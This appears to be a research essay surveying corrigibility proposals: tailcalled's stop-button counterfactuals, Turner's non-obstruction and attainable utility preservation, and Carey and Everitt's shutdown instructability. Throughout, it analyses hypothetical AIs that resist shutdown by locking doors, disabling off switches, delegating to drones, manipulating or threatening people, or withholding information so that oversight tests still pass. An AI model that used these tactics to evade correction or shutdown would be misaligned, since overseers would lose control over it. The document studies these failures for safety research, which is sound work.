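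The same limit applies to the stop button. tailcalled warned that V may give the AI other reasons to hide its faults. Suppose that V is the number of messages a companion app exchanges with its users. In world f, users cannot press the stop button, but they can still put the phone down. The app can therefore raise V by making them feel guilty about leaving. That guilt also makes users less likely to press the button when they can.

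### What the AI still tries to control

A human in world s might trip on the way to the button, so B_s is never certain. The AI can make it more likely by building an elaborate system that watches people for any wish to stop it and presses the button for them. tailcalled didn't think this terrible, but admitted that it could become invasive. The AI also has a reason to keep people alive, since dead people can't show that they would have wanted to press the button. In the worst case, it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. It also isn't clear whose wishes should count. If any one human's wish is enough to stop the AI, it can run only while all of humanity agrees.

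Delegation is a more serious problem. In another of tailcalled's cases, the AI sends out drones to turn the world into paperclips. People press the stop button and the AI shuts down, but the drones carry on and eventually kill everyone. The AI still scores high on both terms, because B requires only that the AI itself stop.

Carey and Everitt, by contrast, say that causal indifference encourages the AI to avoid building subagents that ignore a shutdown. The difference seems to come from the payoff for stopping. In the building-site example, the careful software is worth 100 and 20, and the careless software is worth 101 and −1,000. Under causal indifference with equal weights, the AI values the careful version at 60 and the careless one at −449.5. Under tailcalled's score, with B worth 1 in both cases, the careless version scores 102 and the careful one 101. A developer could fix this by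 making B depend on every machine the AI has started, but would then have to specify which machines those are. tailcalled hoped that a measure of the AI's impact could do this.

The intervention covers people's wish to press the button but not their wish to keep it, so the AI can still raise its score by changing the second wish. If people were so pleased with the AI that they planned to destroy the button, B_s would fall to 0, so the AI has a reason to talk them out of it. In a friendly version that tailcalled describes, the AI explains why people should always be able to stop it, and they decide to trust it. The score does not require the explanation to be honest.

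### Soares's two stories

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, replied to *Stop button* with two stories. On Monday, the AI's prospects get worse until V is worth less to it than the 1 point it gets for a stop, so it considers frightening people into pressing the button. On Tuesday, the AI is preparing to kill everyone because V happens to require it. When people notice and want to stop it, the AI locks every door to the button. It reasons that people's wish to stop it has an ordinary cause, whereas its score covers only wishes caused by an intervention.

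Soares could not see how one design would prevent both problems, because on Monday the AI has to disregard a wish that its own behaviour would cause, and on Tuesday it has to respect such a wish.

tailcalled answered that the training handles both cases. Frightening people changes nothing in either simulated world, since their wish is already fixed, so the AI never learns to do it. Locking the doors means that the human in world s can't stop the AI, which costs it B. In some of these runs the AI will already have done something alarming when the intervention makes people turn against it, so it also learns to leave the doors open in situations like Tuesday's.

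Soares then suggested that the AI might threaten people as an experiment. If nobody runs for the button, the AI must be in world f and can ignore the possibility of shutdown. The experiment would work if people behaved normally for part of a run, as tailcalled's post had suggested. tailcalled called that passage a mistake and corrected it so that an intervention controls people's wish for the whole run, which means a threat would reveal nothing about which world the AI is in.

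If people's wish can be reset later, an AI might also resist a shutdown today because it expects a different wish tomorrow. In response, tailcalled let world s include every course of events in which somebody tries to press the button at some point, and reserved world f for those in which nobody ever does. A single attempt therefore places a course of events in world s, whatever people wish later.

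Soares eventually restated the idea in terms of what the AI believes. The AI is certain that its behaviour doesn't affect how much people want to shut it down, and it pursues B if that wish ever becomes strong enough and V otherwise. Such an AI sees no benefit in hiding that its purposes conflict with people's. Soares thought the observation was worthwhile and the core idea good, but it gave him little reason to expect a satisfying solution.

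One problem is that the AI falsely believes its actions can't affect whether people decide to stop it. Anyone could take its money by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it does something frightening. In tailcalled's example, somebody offers the AI a $100,000 bet on whether it can do something very unsafe without being shut down. The AI thinks the unsafe act won't affect the odds, so it accepts the bet and carries out the act. Taylor had already found the same fault in causal indifference, where the AI acts as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether anybody wants to press it.

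Soares also doubted that training would produce the belief. An intelligent AI would learn from everything else it observes that people react to threats, so it would notice that their wish to shut it down is a strange exception. After training, it would notice that the exception had gone. Its payoff would then refer to an intervention that no longer existed, and it might defend itself while it waited for the intervention to return. Soares argued that the AI could reason this way even if training had never rewarded it, just as people invented condoms, which evolution never rewarded, using abilities that evolution had favoured for other reasons.

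tailcalled replied that a neural network which meets the exception in every run will simply learn the exception. Neither of them had an experiment to settle this. tailcalled's better defence is that a stop button gives the AI little time to discover the truth, because it shuts down soon after the first person objects.

### Why the method fails for meal planning

That defence works only for an AI that stops at the first objection. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled considered an AI that organises food for a meetup, and conceded that Soares's argument was a strong challenge to any use of the method beyond the stop button.

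The stop button extends naturally to a choice between foods, with one imagined world for each food. At the start of each training run, the developers pick a food at random, such as pizza or chili con carne. An intervention then makes people talk about wanting that food, at random moments and for random reasons, and the AI is rewarded if they get that food. What people say is the AI's only evidence about which food the developers picked, so it listens carefully and has no motive to change their minds.

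Real guests object to veal when somebody suggests it, rather than at random moments. The AI can attribute the timing of one such objection to chance, but after many, the better explanation is that its suggestions cause the objections. The AI respected what people said only because it was evidence of which food its reward depends on. If its own suggestions determine what people say, their words no longer provide that evidence, and the AI has no reason to heed them.

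An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that in training an objection directly follows the AI's suggestion one time in ten, by coincidence, and that with real guests it does so nine times in ten. Suppose too that after training the AI puts the odds at a million to one that people don't react to it. Each objection that directly follows a suggestion multiplies by nine the odds that people do react. After seven such objections, those odds are nearly five to one.

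More training of the same kind would hardly help, because seven coincidences in a row happen in only about one in ten million sets of seven objections. An AI that stopped listening to people after seven in a row would therefore lose almost no reward in training. But with real guests, it might stop listening before the end of the first meeting.

The number of possible instructions adds to the problem. A stop button needs one yes-or-no answer, but ten such answers have 1,024 combinations, even ignoring when people give them. As the number of instructions grows, the share of training runs that resemble what real people do becomes tiny. A later design, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, builds an AI out of subagents that each assume a different instruction. To handle a series of instructions, it needs a subagent for every possible sequence. One yes-or-no instruction an hour gives 2²⁴, or about 17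 million, sequences in a day, although a designer might be able to describe them all with one rule.

tailcalled considered several repairs. Developers could score the AI on its worst imagined world instead of the average, but the worst worlds are likely to be extreme and unhelpful. They could make the imagined people react to the AI as real people do, but this gives the AI control over when people speak, and so brings back the motive to influence them. In a comment, tailcalled explored letting people react realistically while the AI treats their reactions as fixed whenever it looks for improvements. The drawback is that each improvement changes the reactions, so the AI's behaviour could get worse or go round in circles. tailcalled still expected counterfactuals about human wishes to be essential to corrigibility, but thought that at least one other critical piece was missing.

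### Finding the wish inside the AI's model

The stop button avoids tailcalled's objection to Turner, because the AI gains nothing by influencing the wish to press, even with a tactic that nobody has thought of. But *Stop button* assumes that the AI has a causal model of the world and that developers can identify the variable in it that means "human wants to press the button". tailcalled suggested building separate models of physics and of people, connected only through people's bodies. The physics model would supply what a person sees and hears, and the person model would supply the person's movements. A developer could then replace the person with one who wants to press the button. The replacement would have to behave as real people do, or the AI might learn to respond only to some odd way of walking up to a button.

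A commenter pointed out that this is progress only if a wish to press a button is easier to identify than other things people want. That seems plausible, since pressing a button is a concrete act, and tailcalled preferred simple behaviours to whole systems of values for this reason. But the AI will exploit whatever the developers leave out. Suppose they identify the attempt to press the button but miss the broader wish to stop the AI. In world f nobody presses the button, but people who distrust the AI can still cut the power or call a regulator. This lowers V_f, so the AI has the same reason to manipulate them as in Taylor's bomb example.

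In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor expected that defining the variable would be difficult in any practical application. Farquhar and colleagues add that developers would have to at least partly observe psychological states such as beliefs, and that deciding which states are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure how much of an action's effect bypasses the delicate variable, so their method also requires a simulator or further assumptions about the causes.

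Each further decision the developers want to protect needs its own variable, and some of these variables are much vaguer than a wish to press a button. For example, tailcalled wondered about a world in which everybody already trusts the AI, as a way to remove its remaining motive to win people's confidence, but thought that trust might be much harder to define.

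## Testing whether the human can still reach their own goals

The counterfactual designs need a variable for every wish or belief that the AI is supposed to leave alone. Turner also proposed a test that needs no such list, because it measures what people can still achieve once the AI is running, not what the AI does to their minds. If they can achieve less than before, the AI has hindered them, whether by lying, flattering them or locking a door.

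In his simplest example, a person asks an AI which shoes to buy. If they would end up with blue shoes no matter which shoes they originally wanted, the AI has probably manipulated them. The table compares this AI with two other advisers.

| Shoes the person wanted | Bought after honest advice | Bought from an adviser who pushes blue | Bought from an adviser who swaps red and black |
|---|---|---|---|
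| Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Red | Red | Blue | Black |
| Black | Black | Blue | Red |

When the adviser pushes blue, an observer can't learn anything about a customer's preference from the purchase. This adviser therefore fails the test, and nobody has to know how the pushing works. But the adviser who swaps red and black passes, even though two customers in three get the wrong shoes, and the chatbot that reverses requests would pass too. An honest adviser would fail if the red and black pairs fell apart in the rain and everyone who learned this bought blue. The test gets these cases wrong because it depends on what people chose, not on how well the choice served them.

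### Non-obstruction

Turner's formal condition, non-obstruction, compares payoffs instead of choices. It has three ingredients:

- S is a set of goals that the human might have. Each goal P is a payoff function, which gives every possible ending a score.
- pol(P) is the policy the human would follow if their goal were P.
- V_P(on) is the payoff, scored by P, that the human can expect from following pol(P) after switching the AI on. V_P(off) is the same quantity if they leave it off. Turner calls these values the human's attainable utility for P.

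The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S. The human's policy changes with P, but the AI's policy stays the same because the AI doesn't know which goal the human has. Turner would tolerate very small losses and measure payoffs over a limited period, such as a year. S should be broad but can't include every goal, because any AI that is switched on obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

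In his example, a human decides whether to switch on an AI in a game that ends in pancakes, donuts or dogs. If the AI stays off, the human can choose donuts or dogs, but not pancakes. If the AI is on, it chooses among all three and the human makes no further choices. The table gives the human 1 point for their favourite ending and 0 for the others. The last column adds an AI that asks people what they want and provides it.

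| The human's favourite | AI off | AI always picks pancakes | AI always picks donuts | AI always picks dogs | AI asks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pancake AI obstructs people who want donuts or dogs. The donut AI obstructs only people who want dogs, because those who want pancakes couldn't have had them anyway. Turner admits the original game is unfair to the AI, since any fixed choice obstructs someone. The AI that asks first obstructs nobody, because the outcome still depends on what the human wants.

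The same comparison detects harmful manipulation without having to define manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot model, a user with no chatbot gets 0 points. The hook makes everyone stay, which gives −1 to users who want to leave, so it obstructs them. Any other reply with the same result also obstructs them, including one nobody has thought of yet. This answers tailcalled's complaint that an AI is free to use any manipulation its designers forget to define, at least when the manipulation leaves someone worse off than they would be without the AI.

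The test's result still depends on which goals the modeller puts in S. The chatbot that reverses the user's request and then does the opposite gives its two users payoffs of +1 and 0, so it obstructs neither. Carey and Everitt add a user who only wants the chatbot to do as they ask. The chatbot disobeys this user every time, for an average payoff of −1, so it fails the test.

The condition also allows manipulation that comes with a large enough benefit. Suppose an assistant finds a customer a £500 saving and then pressures them into a £100 subscription they don't want. The customer is still £400 better off than without the assistant. The prosecutor who designs misleading but honest investigations also meets the condition, since the judge does no worse than if she had heard nothing.

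### Why non-obstruction is not the same as corrigibility

Turner regards non-obstruction as the reason people want corrigibility. Nobody knows exactly which goal to give an AI, so it should at least not get in the way of the goals people might turn out to have. An AI that lets people correct it usually meets this standard, because people can change whatever it does badly. Carey and Everitt later proved a version of this link, which also depends on the human's judgement.

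An AI can be corrigible and still obstruct people, for example if it accepts every correction but acts so fast that the damage is done before anyone can make one. An AI that nobody can correct might also obstruct no one, if it hides somewhere, replaces the little energy it used and leaves people alone. Turner doesn't mind that this second AI is incorrigible, because switching it on doesn't make it harder for people to reach their goals.

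One commenter thought this undersold corrigibility, because if an AI acts slowly enough, people can keep correcting it until it actively helps them, whereas non-obstruction only guarantees that they are no worse off. Turner agreed that corrigibility might guarantee more under the right conditions, but thought those conditions would depend on how intelligent the humans are and what goals they have.

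### Limiting how much the AI changes its own abilities

Attainable utility preservation, an earlier method of Turner's, measures what the AI itself can achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the case where designers give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Breaking the machine would have made the robot worse at many goals, probably including the one it should have had, so the method penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of extra goals. Turner said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he wanted the agent to do well even if it didn't know the human goal it would eventually have to pursue.

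The penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of extra goal i the agent could achieve after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, with values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. A shortcut through the factory earns 1 point but breaks a machine, which lowers these values to 2 and 5. The penalty is 8 + 1 = 9 and the scale is 16. With λ at 0.67, the strength used in most of the tests, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 9/16, or about 0.62, which is less than a slower route that earns 0.8 and breaks nothing.

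The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test, five were enough to stop the agent from causing the damage.

Another of their tests, Correction, has an off switch. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but it shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. It can't reach the goal within two steps, so the best result is for it to accept shutdown and earn nothing. An ordinary agent disabled the switch. The agent with the full penalty left it alone because staying on would have greatly changed its abilities, since an agent that has shut down can't pursue any goal.

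This result depended on details of the penalty. The table compares versions of the agent in Correction and four other small grid environments.

| Version | Left the off switch alone | Failures in the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | None |
| Penalises only losses of ability | No | None |
| Compares each action with doing nothing for one step | No | None |
| Compares with the starting state | No | Blocked a pallet that it should have left alone |
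| Compares with never having acted | Yes | Saved a vase, then put it back to be broken |
| Ordinary agent, no penalty | No | Jammed a crate into a corner and bumped into a person |

The version that penalises only losses disabled the switch because staying on is a gain in ability. The one-step version failed because it makes its comparison too early. In Turner and colleagues' example, the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, with later steps counting slightly less. With the discount used in their tests, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. The full method compares the two options several steps later, when the agent that disabled the switch is still running and the one that did nothing has shut down, so the penalty is 250.

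The tests show that a general penalty can make an agent accept shutdown even though its designers never told it to leave the switch alone. But the environments were tiny, and the agents that used the full method had perfect models of them.

### Why the reward depends on the environment

One problem Turner found with rewarding correction is that the agent's ranking of final states stays the same when people change their minds. Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem because its penalty does change. The agent works out its abilities from the environment dynamics, which include what people are about to do.

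In the environment with states A, B and C, suppose people are about to make the agent stay in A. If it does nothing, it gets stuck there. If it disables correction, it can still move around, and it is penalised because its abilities differ from what they would have been had it done nothing. If people decide on C instead, doing nothing leaves the agent stuck in C, and the same formula penalises it for avoiding that. The agent doesn't need a separate description of what people want, because their decision determines what happens if it does nothing.

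Turner still doesn't consider the method a solution. It makes an agent accept shutdown in a fairly narrow range of situations, in which the agent would shut down almost immediately if it did nothing. This falls far short of reliably letting people change the agent's policy.

The penalty also fails to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Suppose people will shut an AI down unless it shows them a good test result. A genuine result and a forged one would both keep it running, so they change its abilities by the same amount and incur the same penalty. An AI that talks somebody out of learning the piano may incur almost no penalty, because its own abilities hardly change. Carey and Everitt suggest the method for the more limited purpose of keeping an AI's effects small or reversible, so that shutting it down does no harm.

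### How capable the human is

Non-obstruction does measure the human's abilities, but it relies on pol to describe them. Turner intends pol(P) to reflect how people would act given their intelligence. He says that if people were vastly more intelligent, even an AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips might not obstruct them, because they could easily stop it.

If a modeller makes pol(P) too capable, the test no longer detects manipulation. A perfectly informed user who wants to leave would recognise the chatbot's hook and ask to stop, so the test would show no loss from the hook. The test detects the hook only if pol describes a user who falls for it. The modeller therefore still has to know how people respond to manipulation, even though the condition doesn't mention it. Applying Turner's information-based measure requires similar knowledge, because the modeller has to determine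 which policies are accessible to a human.

Joe Collman, who wrote a detailed critique of non-obstruction, pointed out that if pol overestimates how wisely people act, an AI could exploit the error by arranging matters so that people do well if they act wisely and disastrously if they don't. Suppose an AI offers someone a contract under which a careful reader gains 10 points and anyone else loses 50. If pol describes a careful reader, switching the AI on appears to gain the person 10 points, but if the real person signs without reading, they lose 50.

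Turner agreed that nobody can calculate pol for real people. He replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for choosing an AI's actions. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a method for reaching the moon. This is a fair defence of the concept, but a developer still can't use the condition to check a particular AI without first building a model of how people think and make mistakes.

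### When helping most people counts as obstruction

Collman's main objection applies even if pol is accurate. Non-obstruction forbids a noticeable loss for any goal in S, however large the gains for other goals. An AI passes if it raises the score for one goal by 1 point and leaves the rest unchanged, but fails if it lowers the score for one goal by 1 point and raises the scores for all the others by 10.

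The rule can stop an AI from giving people useful information. In a version of Collman's example, people can't yet tell whether their real goal is P or Q, because both have called for the same actions so far. Their current plan happens to suit Q. The AI knows of a compromise that is almost as good for Q and much better for P, but the rule can stop it from telling them.

| | Payoff if the real goal is Q | Payoff if the real goal is P |
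|---|---|---|
| AI off, people follow their current plan | 100 | 40 |
| AI tells people about the compromise | 99 | 90 |

Anyone unsure of their goal would want to hear about the compromise. But if their real goal is Q, they will still choose the compromise once they hear about it, and end up 1 point worse off than without the AI. The condition therefore counts honest advice to people who don't yet know what they want as obstruction, and requires the AI to keep quiet.

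Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and Collman agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For example, people might need to keep only 98% of what they could have achieved without the AI. The compromise would then pass, but it would still fail if it were worth 95 for Q, even if it were also worth 95 for P. Collman did not know how to work out the right margin for a given set of goals. Small losses can also add up. If people switch on 35 AIs in turn, and each removes 2% of what they could achieve just before, they are left with less than half of their original ability.

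Collman thought that the rule could also lock in people's mistakes. Without the AI, people might accidentally become extremely good at pursuing some narrow goal. In his deliberately silly example, they release a powerful optimiser too early, and it turns the world into a paradise for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. If S includes that goal, someone who has it does extremely well with the AI off, so a non-obstructive AI has to do at least as well for them. It therefore can't steer people towards a broader future that they would like much better. It might even have to make the hairstyle paradise permanent, because it can predict that people would otherwise realise their mistake and abandon it.

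Turner doubted that this situation was likely. V_P(off) assumes that people try their hardest to achieve P, and he expected them to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. Collman answered that people who try hard can still make catastrophic mistakes, and that the problem arises even if they make them for only some of the goals in S. How often the AI would have to lock in a mistake therefore depends on how badly people would do without it, which neither of them could show. The information example only requires people to be unsure what they want, even if they would make no catastrophic mistakes. Such people probably have the most use for advice.

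Collman tried other versions of the condition, including one whose baseline is what people could achieve if the AI were off but they knew everything it knows. This would remove the AI's reason to withhold the compromise, since the people in the baseline would already know about it. But they would also be much more capable than real people, and Collman came to think that the version would fail for that reason. He had also suggested making the AI maximise people's total ability across all the goals in S, so that large gains could outweigh small losses, but he later decided that this missed the point because it looked nothing like corrigibility.

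### What "off" means

The condition also requires a description of the world without the AI, and a strange description can make almost any AI look good or bad. If another AI is about to kill everyone, an AI that kills everyone first is non-obstructive, because people lose nothing by switching it on. One commenter imagined people who respond to a failed start by rebooting the AI or switching on a very similar one. The AI is then compared with a world that contains a near copy of it, where people would have rebooted another copy if that one had failed to start.

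Turner thought that common sense could exclude these cases. He suggested that the designers ask what they could achieve through their own efforts in a limited time, such as a month, without assuming that they would build another AI. He also gave an example in which it would be misleading to compare each AI with the world just before it arrives. Suppose companies switch on a series of AI systems that push people to click on advertisements, and each system makes people's other goals slightly harder to achieve. By the time a weak but well-meaning AI is switched on, people have so little control left that this AI can easily avoid making things worse. Turner would therefore compare the AI with an earlier state of affairs, such as the early 21st century.

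Collman objected that a world without powerful optimisers is hard to define, since people might become powerful optimisers through better biology and closer connections. He argued that if designers want an AI to beat some moderate standard for every goal, they should state that standard directly instead of deriving it from a complicated imaginary world.

Carey and Everitt use a more definite baseline in their formal version, which compares letting the AI continue with shutting it down. Nobody has to guess what people would have built instead, but an AI can pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital scores 100 points without an AI. The AI takes over its records so clumsily that the score falls to 80, but shutting it down would now lower the score to 20. Compared with shutting it down now, the AI appears to gain the hospital 60 points, even though the hospital is 20 points worse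 off than if it had never switched the AI on.

### When the AI changes the goal

Even with a sensible baseline and an accurate pol, non-obstruction takes the person's goal P as given. Carey and Everitt represent a change in values as an intervention, so the modeller replaces the person's payoff function by hand and adjusts their behaviour to match. This shows how the AI would treat people who want different things, but not whether the AI caused them to want those things.

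Suppose a customer wants red shoes, and over several weeks an AI gets them to love blue ones instead. They buy blue shoes and are delighted. Whether the AI obstructed the customer depends on what the modeller assumes.

| What the customer does | Goal used to score the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing red shoes, whatever the AI says | Red shoes | Buys red, so the AI passes |
| Comes to want blue shoes and buys them | Red shoes | Buys blue, so the AI fails |
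| Comes to want blue shoes and buys them | Blue shoes | Buys blue, so the AI passes |

If pol("red shoes") describes someone who pursues red shoes to the end, the AI's influence on their taste doesn't affect the calculation. If it describes someone whose taste can change, and the modeller scores them by the original goal, the AI fails the test. This version is closest to the shoe test, which is based on what people wanted to begin with. But a friend who persuades the customer to try on a blue pair, which the customer ends up preferring, also fails, as does a teacher whose lessons lead a student to give up banking for medicine. If the modeller scores by the new goal instead, the friend and the teacher pass, but so do an AI that makes people want whatever is easiest to supply and the AI that shows Bob conspiracy theories until he wants more of them.

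Turner acknowledges that giving a human a single payoff function is unrealistic. Without that assumption, he says, non-obstruction may stop making sense, and people may have to rely on what the AI is trying to do. Carey and Everitt's related condition has a similar gap, because it still allows an AI to influence a person's mood or preferences if letting the AI continue does enough good to make up for it. To distinguish the AI's manipulation from the teacher's legitimate influence, a designer would have to examine how the person's values changed, as measures of value change attempt to do.

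## Requiring obedience, sound human judgement and truthfulness as separate conditions

Non-obstruction tests an AI with a single comparison of payoffs, so an AI that fails may have ignored people, misled them or both. Carey and Everitt separate these failures by asking whether the AI stops when people tell it to, whether people tell it to stop when they should, and whether stopping is safe. Nayebi adds a rule that the AI may say only true things. Neither proposal contains a list of manipulative acts, so both are possible answers to tailcalled's objection.

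### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt work with a causal model that they call a shutdown problem. It has five main variables, and each can affect the later ones:

- D₁ is what the AI does before the human makes a request.
- H is the request, with 0 for "stop".
- D₂ is how the AI responds to the request.
- S is 0 if the AI has shut down, along with any other agents it created.
- U is the human's payoff, with 0 as a neutral level.

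D₂ and S are separate because an AI may try to stop and fail, for example if it has already built helpers that ignore the request. A human may also pull the plug, which shuts the AI down regardless of what it chooses at D₂. The model allows any rule for how the human makes requests, so it doesn't assume that people are rational.

An AI's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. In the formulas, I_H is the information the human has when making the request, and U_{S=0} is the payoff if an intervention shuts the AI down.

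1. Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks the AI to stop, it certainly stops.
2. Vigilance: if E[U | I_H] < E[U_{S=0} | I_H], then H = 0. The human asks the AI to stop whenever, on the information they have, continuing is worse than stopping. The AI must ensure this with probability 1.
3. Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

The third condition, caution, is meant to rule out an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's records so clumsily that the hospital can no longer do without it. That AI fails caution, provided the modeller sets 0 at the hospital's score before the AI arrived.

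### Why the conditions protect the human

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected payoff is at least 0. In an invented example that illustrates the proof, an operator sees one of three reports and then decides whether to stop the AI.

| Report | How often it appears | Payoff if the AI continues | Payoff if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 30% | −1 | 1 |
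| Alarming | 20% | −20 | −1 |

An AI that always continues has an expected payoff of 2 − 0.3 − 4 = −2.3. An AI that always stops has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the AI is cautious. A vigilant operator asks it to stop after a mixed or alarming report, and an obedient AI does so. The operator's expected payoff is then 2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.1.

Carey and Everitt prove the general result by dividing the human's possible information into two groups. In the first, continuing is worse than shutting down. Vigilance ensures that the human asks for shutdown and obedience ensures that it happens, so the human gets exactly the shutdown payoff. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so the human gets at least the shutdown payoff. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the payoff from always shutting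 down is at least 0.

This guarantees very little beyond the minimum. A nervous operator who also stops the AI after every good report still counts as vigilant, because the condition allows unnecessary stop requests. Yet this operator's expected value is only 0.1.

### The chatbot under the three conditions

In Carey and Everitt's chatbot model, shutdown always gives the user a utility of 0, so every policy is cautious and only the other two conditions distinguish between them. The table includes the hook, the variant that makes every user ask to continue.

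| The chatbot's policy | Obedient | User always vigilant | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk, then obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Plain talk, then always continue | No | Yes | 0 |
| Hook, then obey | Yes | No | 0 |
| Reverse the request, then obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Reverse the request, then do the opposite of it | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The hook fails vigilance because users who want to leave ask to continue, and the chatbot then keeps talking to them. The hook's average payoff of 0 would count as acceptable, so a test of the payoff alone would miss it.

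Under the last policy the chatbot manipulates everybody, but unlike the hook, this policy satisfies vigilance. A user who wants to leave and asks to continue gets what they want, because the chatbot does the opposite of what they ask. Vigilance takes the AI's actual policy into account, and under this one asking to continue is never worse than stopping, so the user never needs to ask for shutdown. The policy fails obedience, because the chatbot carries on if somebody sets H to 0 by intervention.

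The example writes manipulation into the environment's rules, much as Turner does, with a variable M for manipulation and the rule H = M ⊕ L. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so H is 1 when exactly one of M and L is 1. But the vigilance formula contains neither M nor this rule. If a modeller replaced M with flattery, a badly timed question or a tactic that nobody has named, the test would still be whether users request shutdown when continuing is worse. The modeller has to predict how each tactic affects the request, but doesn't have to decide which tactics are manipulative.

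Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability for a particular AI with a particular human, so the same frightening warning can meet the condition with a calm operator but not with an anxious one.

### A vigilant human who knows too little

Vigilance depends on what the human knows, and the AI may control much of that. The following example is not Carey and Everitt's. An AI is working on a project for its operator. If the AI continues, the project is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the operator, and if it stops, the project is worth 0. The AI knows which of the two values the project would have if it continued.

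If the AI tells the operator, the operator stops the bad project and expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1. If the AI says nothing, continuing is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so the operator sensibly leaves it on. The operator counts as vigilant and the AI is obedient and cautious, so the AI meets all three conditions even though its silence halves the operator's expected value.

The next table adds a worse project, equally likely to be worth +1 or −2, and two other ways for the AI to communicate. A good project always passes the selective test, and a bad project passes it half the time. The AI reports the result truthfully.

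| What the AI tells the operator | Operator's expected payoff, +2 or −1 | Operator's expected payoff, +1 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of project it is | 1, vigilant | 0.5, vigilant |
| Nothing | 0.5, vigilant | 0, vigilant |
| The result of the selective test | 0.75, vigilant | 0, vigilant |
| "The project is good", whatever the truth, and the operator believes it | 0.5, vigilant | −0.5, not vigilant |

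When the AI says nothing about the worse project, the operator turns it off, because continuing would lose 0.5 on average. The lie makes the operator leave the AI on, which violates vigilance. The same lie about the better project doesn't violate vigilance, because the operator, though deceived, still makes the decision that the evidence supports. The AI says "the project is good" whether or not it is, so its words carry no information, and continuing is still worth 0.5 on average.

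The selective test works like the prosecutor's investigation. The worse project passes it 75% of the time, and two-thirds of the projects that pass are good. Continuing after a pass is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as stopping, so the operator has no reason to ask for shutdown. The AI keeps running in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and the operator gains nothing from having it.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. These examples show that their claim is too strong. Such an AI can't keep people in an arrangement that is bad on average according to the evidence they have, but it can stop them from finding out which cases are bad.

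A designer could close this gap by calculating vigilance from what the AI knows rather than what the human knows. The human would then fail to be vigilant whenever they left a bad project running, and the AI would have to prevent that by telling them. But a very capable AI may know things it couldn't honestly explain in time. The human would then have to ask for shutdown for reasons they couldn't understand, which comes close to having the AI make the decision.

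The three conditions deal better with threats. If an AI makes an empty threat and the operator leaves it on out of fear when shutting it down would be better, the operator isn't vigilant. If the AI would carry out the threat, shutting it down may be worse than leaving it on, so an operator who gives in can still be vigilant. Caution rules out this second kind of threat if the damage from carrying it out makes the average payoff from shutdown negative.

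The conditions also permit manipulation that comes with enough benefit. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant by making them too frightened to let it do anything, because someone who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant.

### What the link with non-obstruction requires

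Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the human's goals and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before.

One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. The change leaves the human vigilant, and it can't affect obedience, because obedience concerns what happens after somebody sets the request by hand. So for the human with the new goals too, letting the AI continue is at least as good as shutting it down.

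The other direction explains why the conditions have to hold with certainty. For any AI that ever disobeys or lets the human's vigilance lapse, Carey and Everitt construct a person for whom that failure is so harmful that having the AI is worse than having none. Suppose an AI ignores a stop request in one interaction in a thousand and is otherwise worth 10 points on average. For a person who would lose 20,000 points by being ignored, the AI is worth about −10 points.

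The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which leaves out some important cases. For example, a user might come to enjoy a chatbot so much that they stop noticing when a conversation has gone on too long. Their goals and their attention would then have changed together, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the changed user.

Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment, which requires an AI to shut down whenever continuing is worse than stopping, whatever the human requests. This would help where nobody can supervise the AI all the time, and combined with caution it guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0. But the chatbot that reverses requests and then does the opposite is shutdown aligned, and it fails a user who just wants it to obey.

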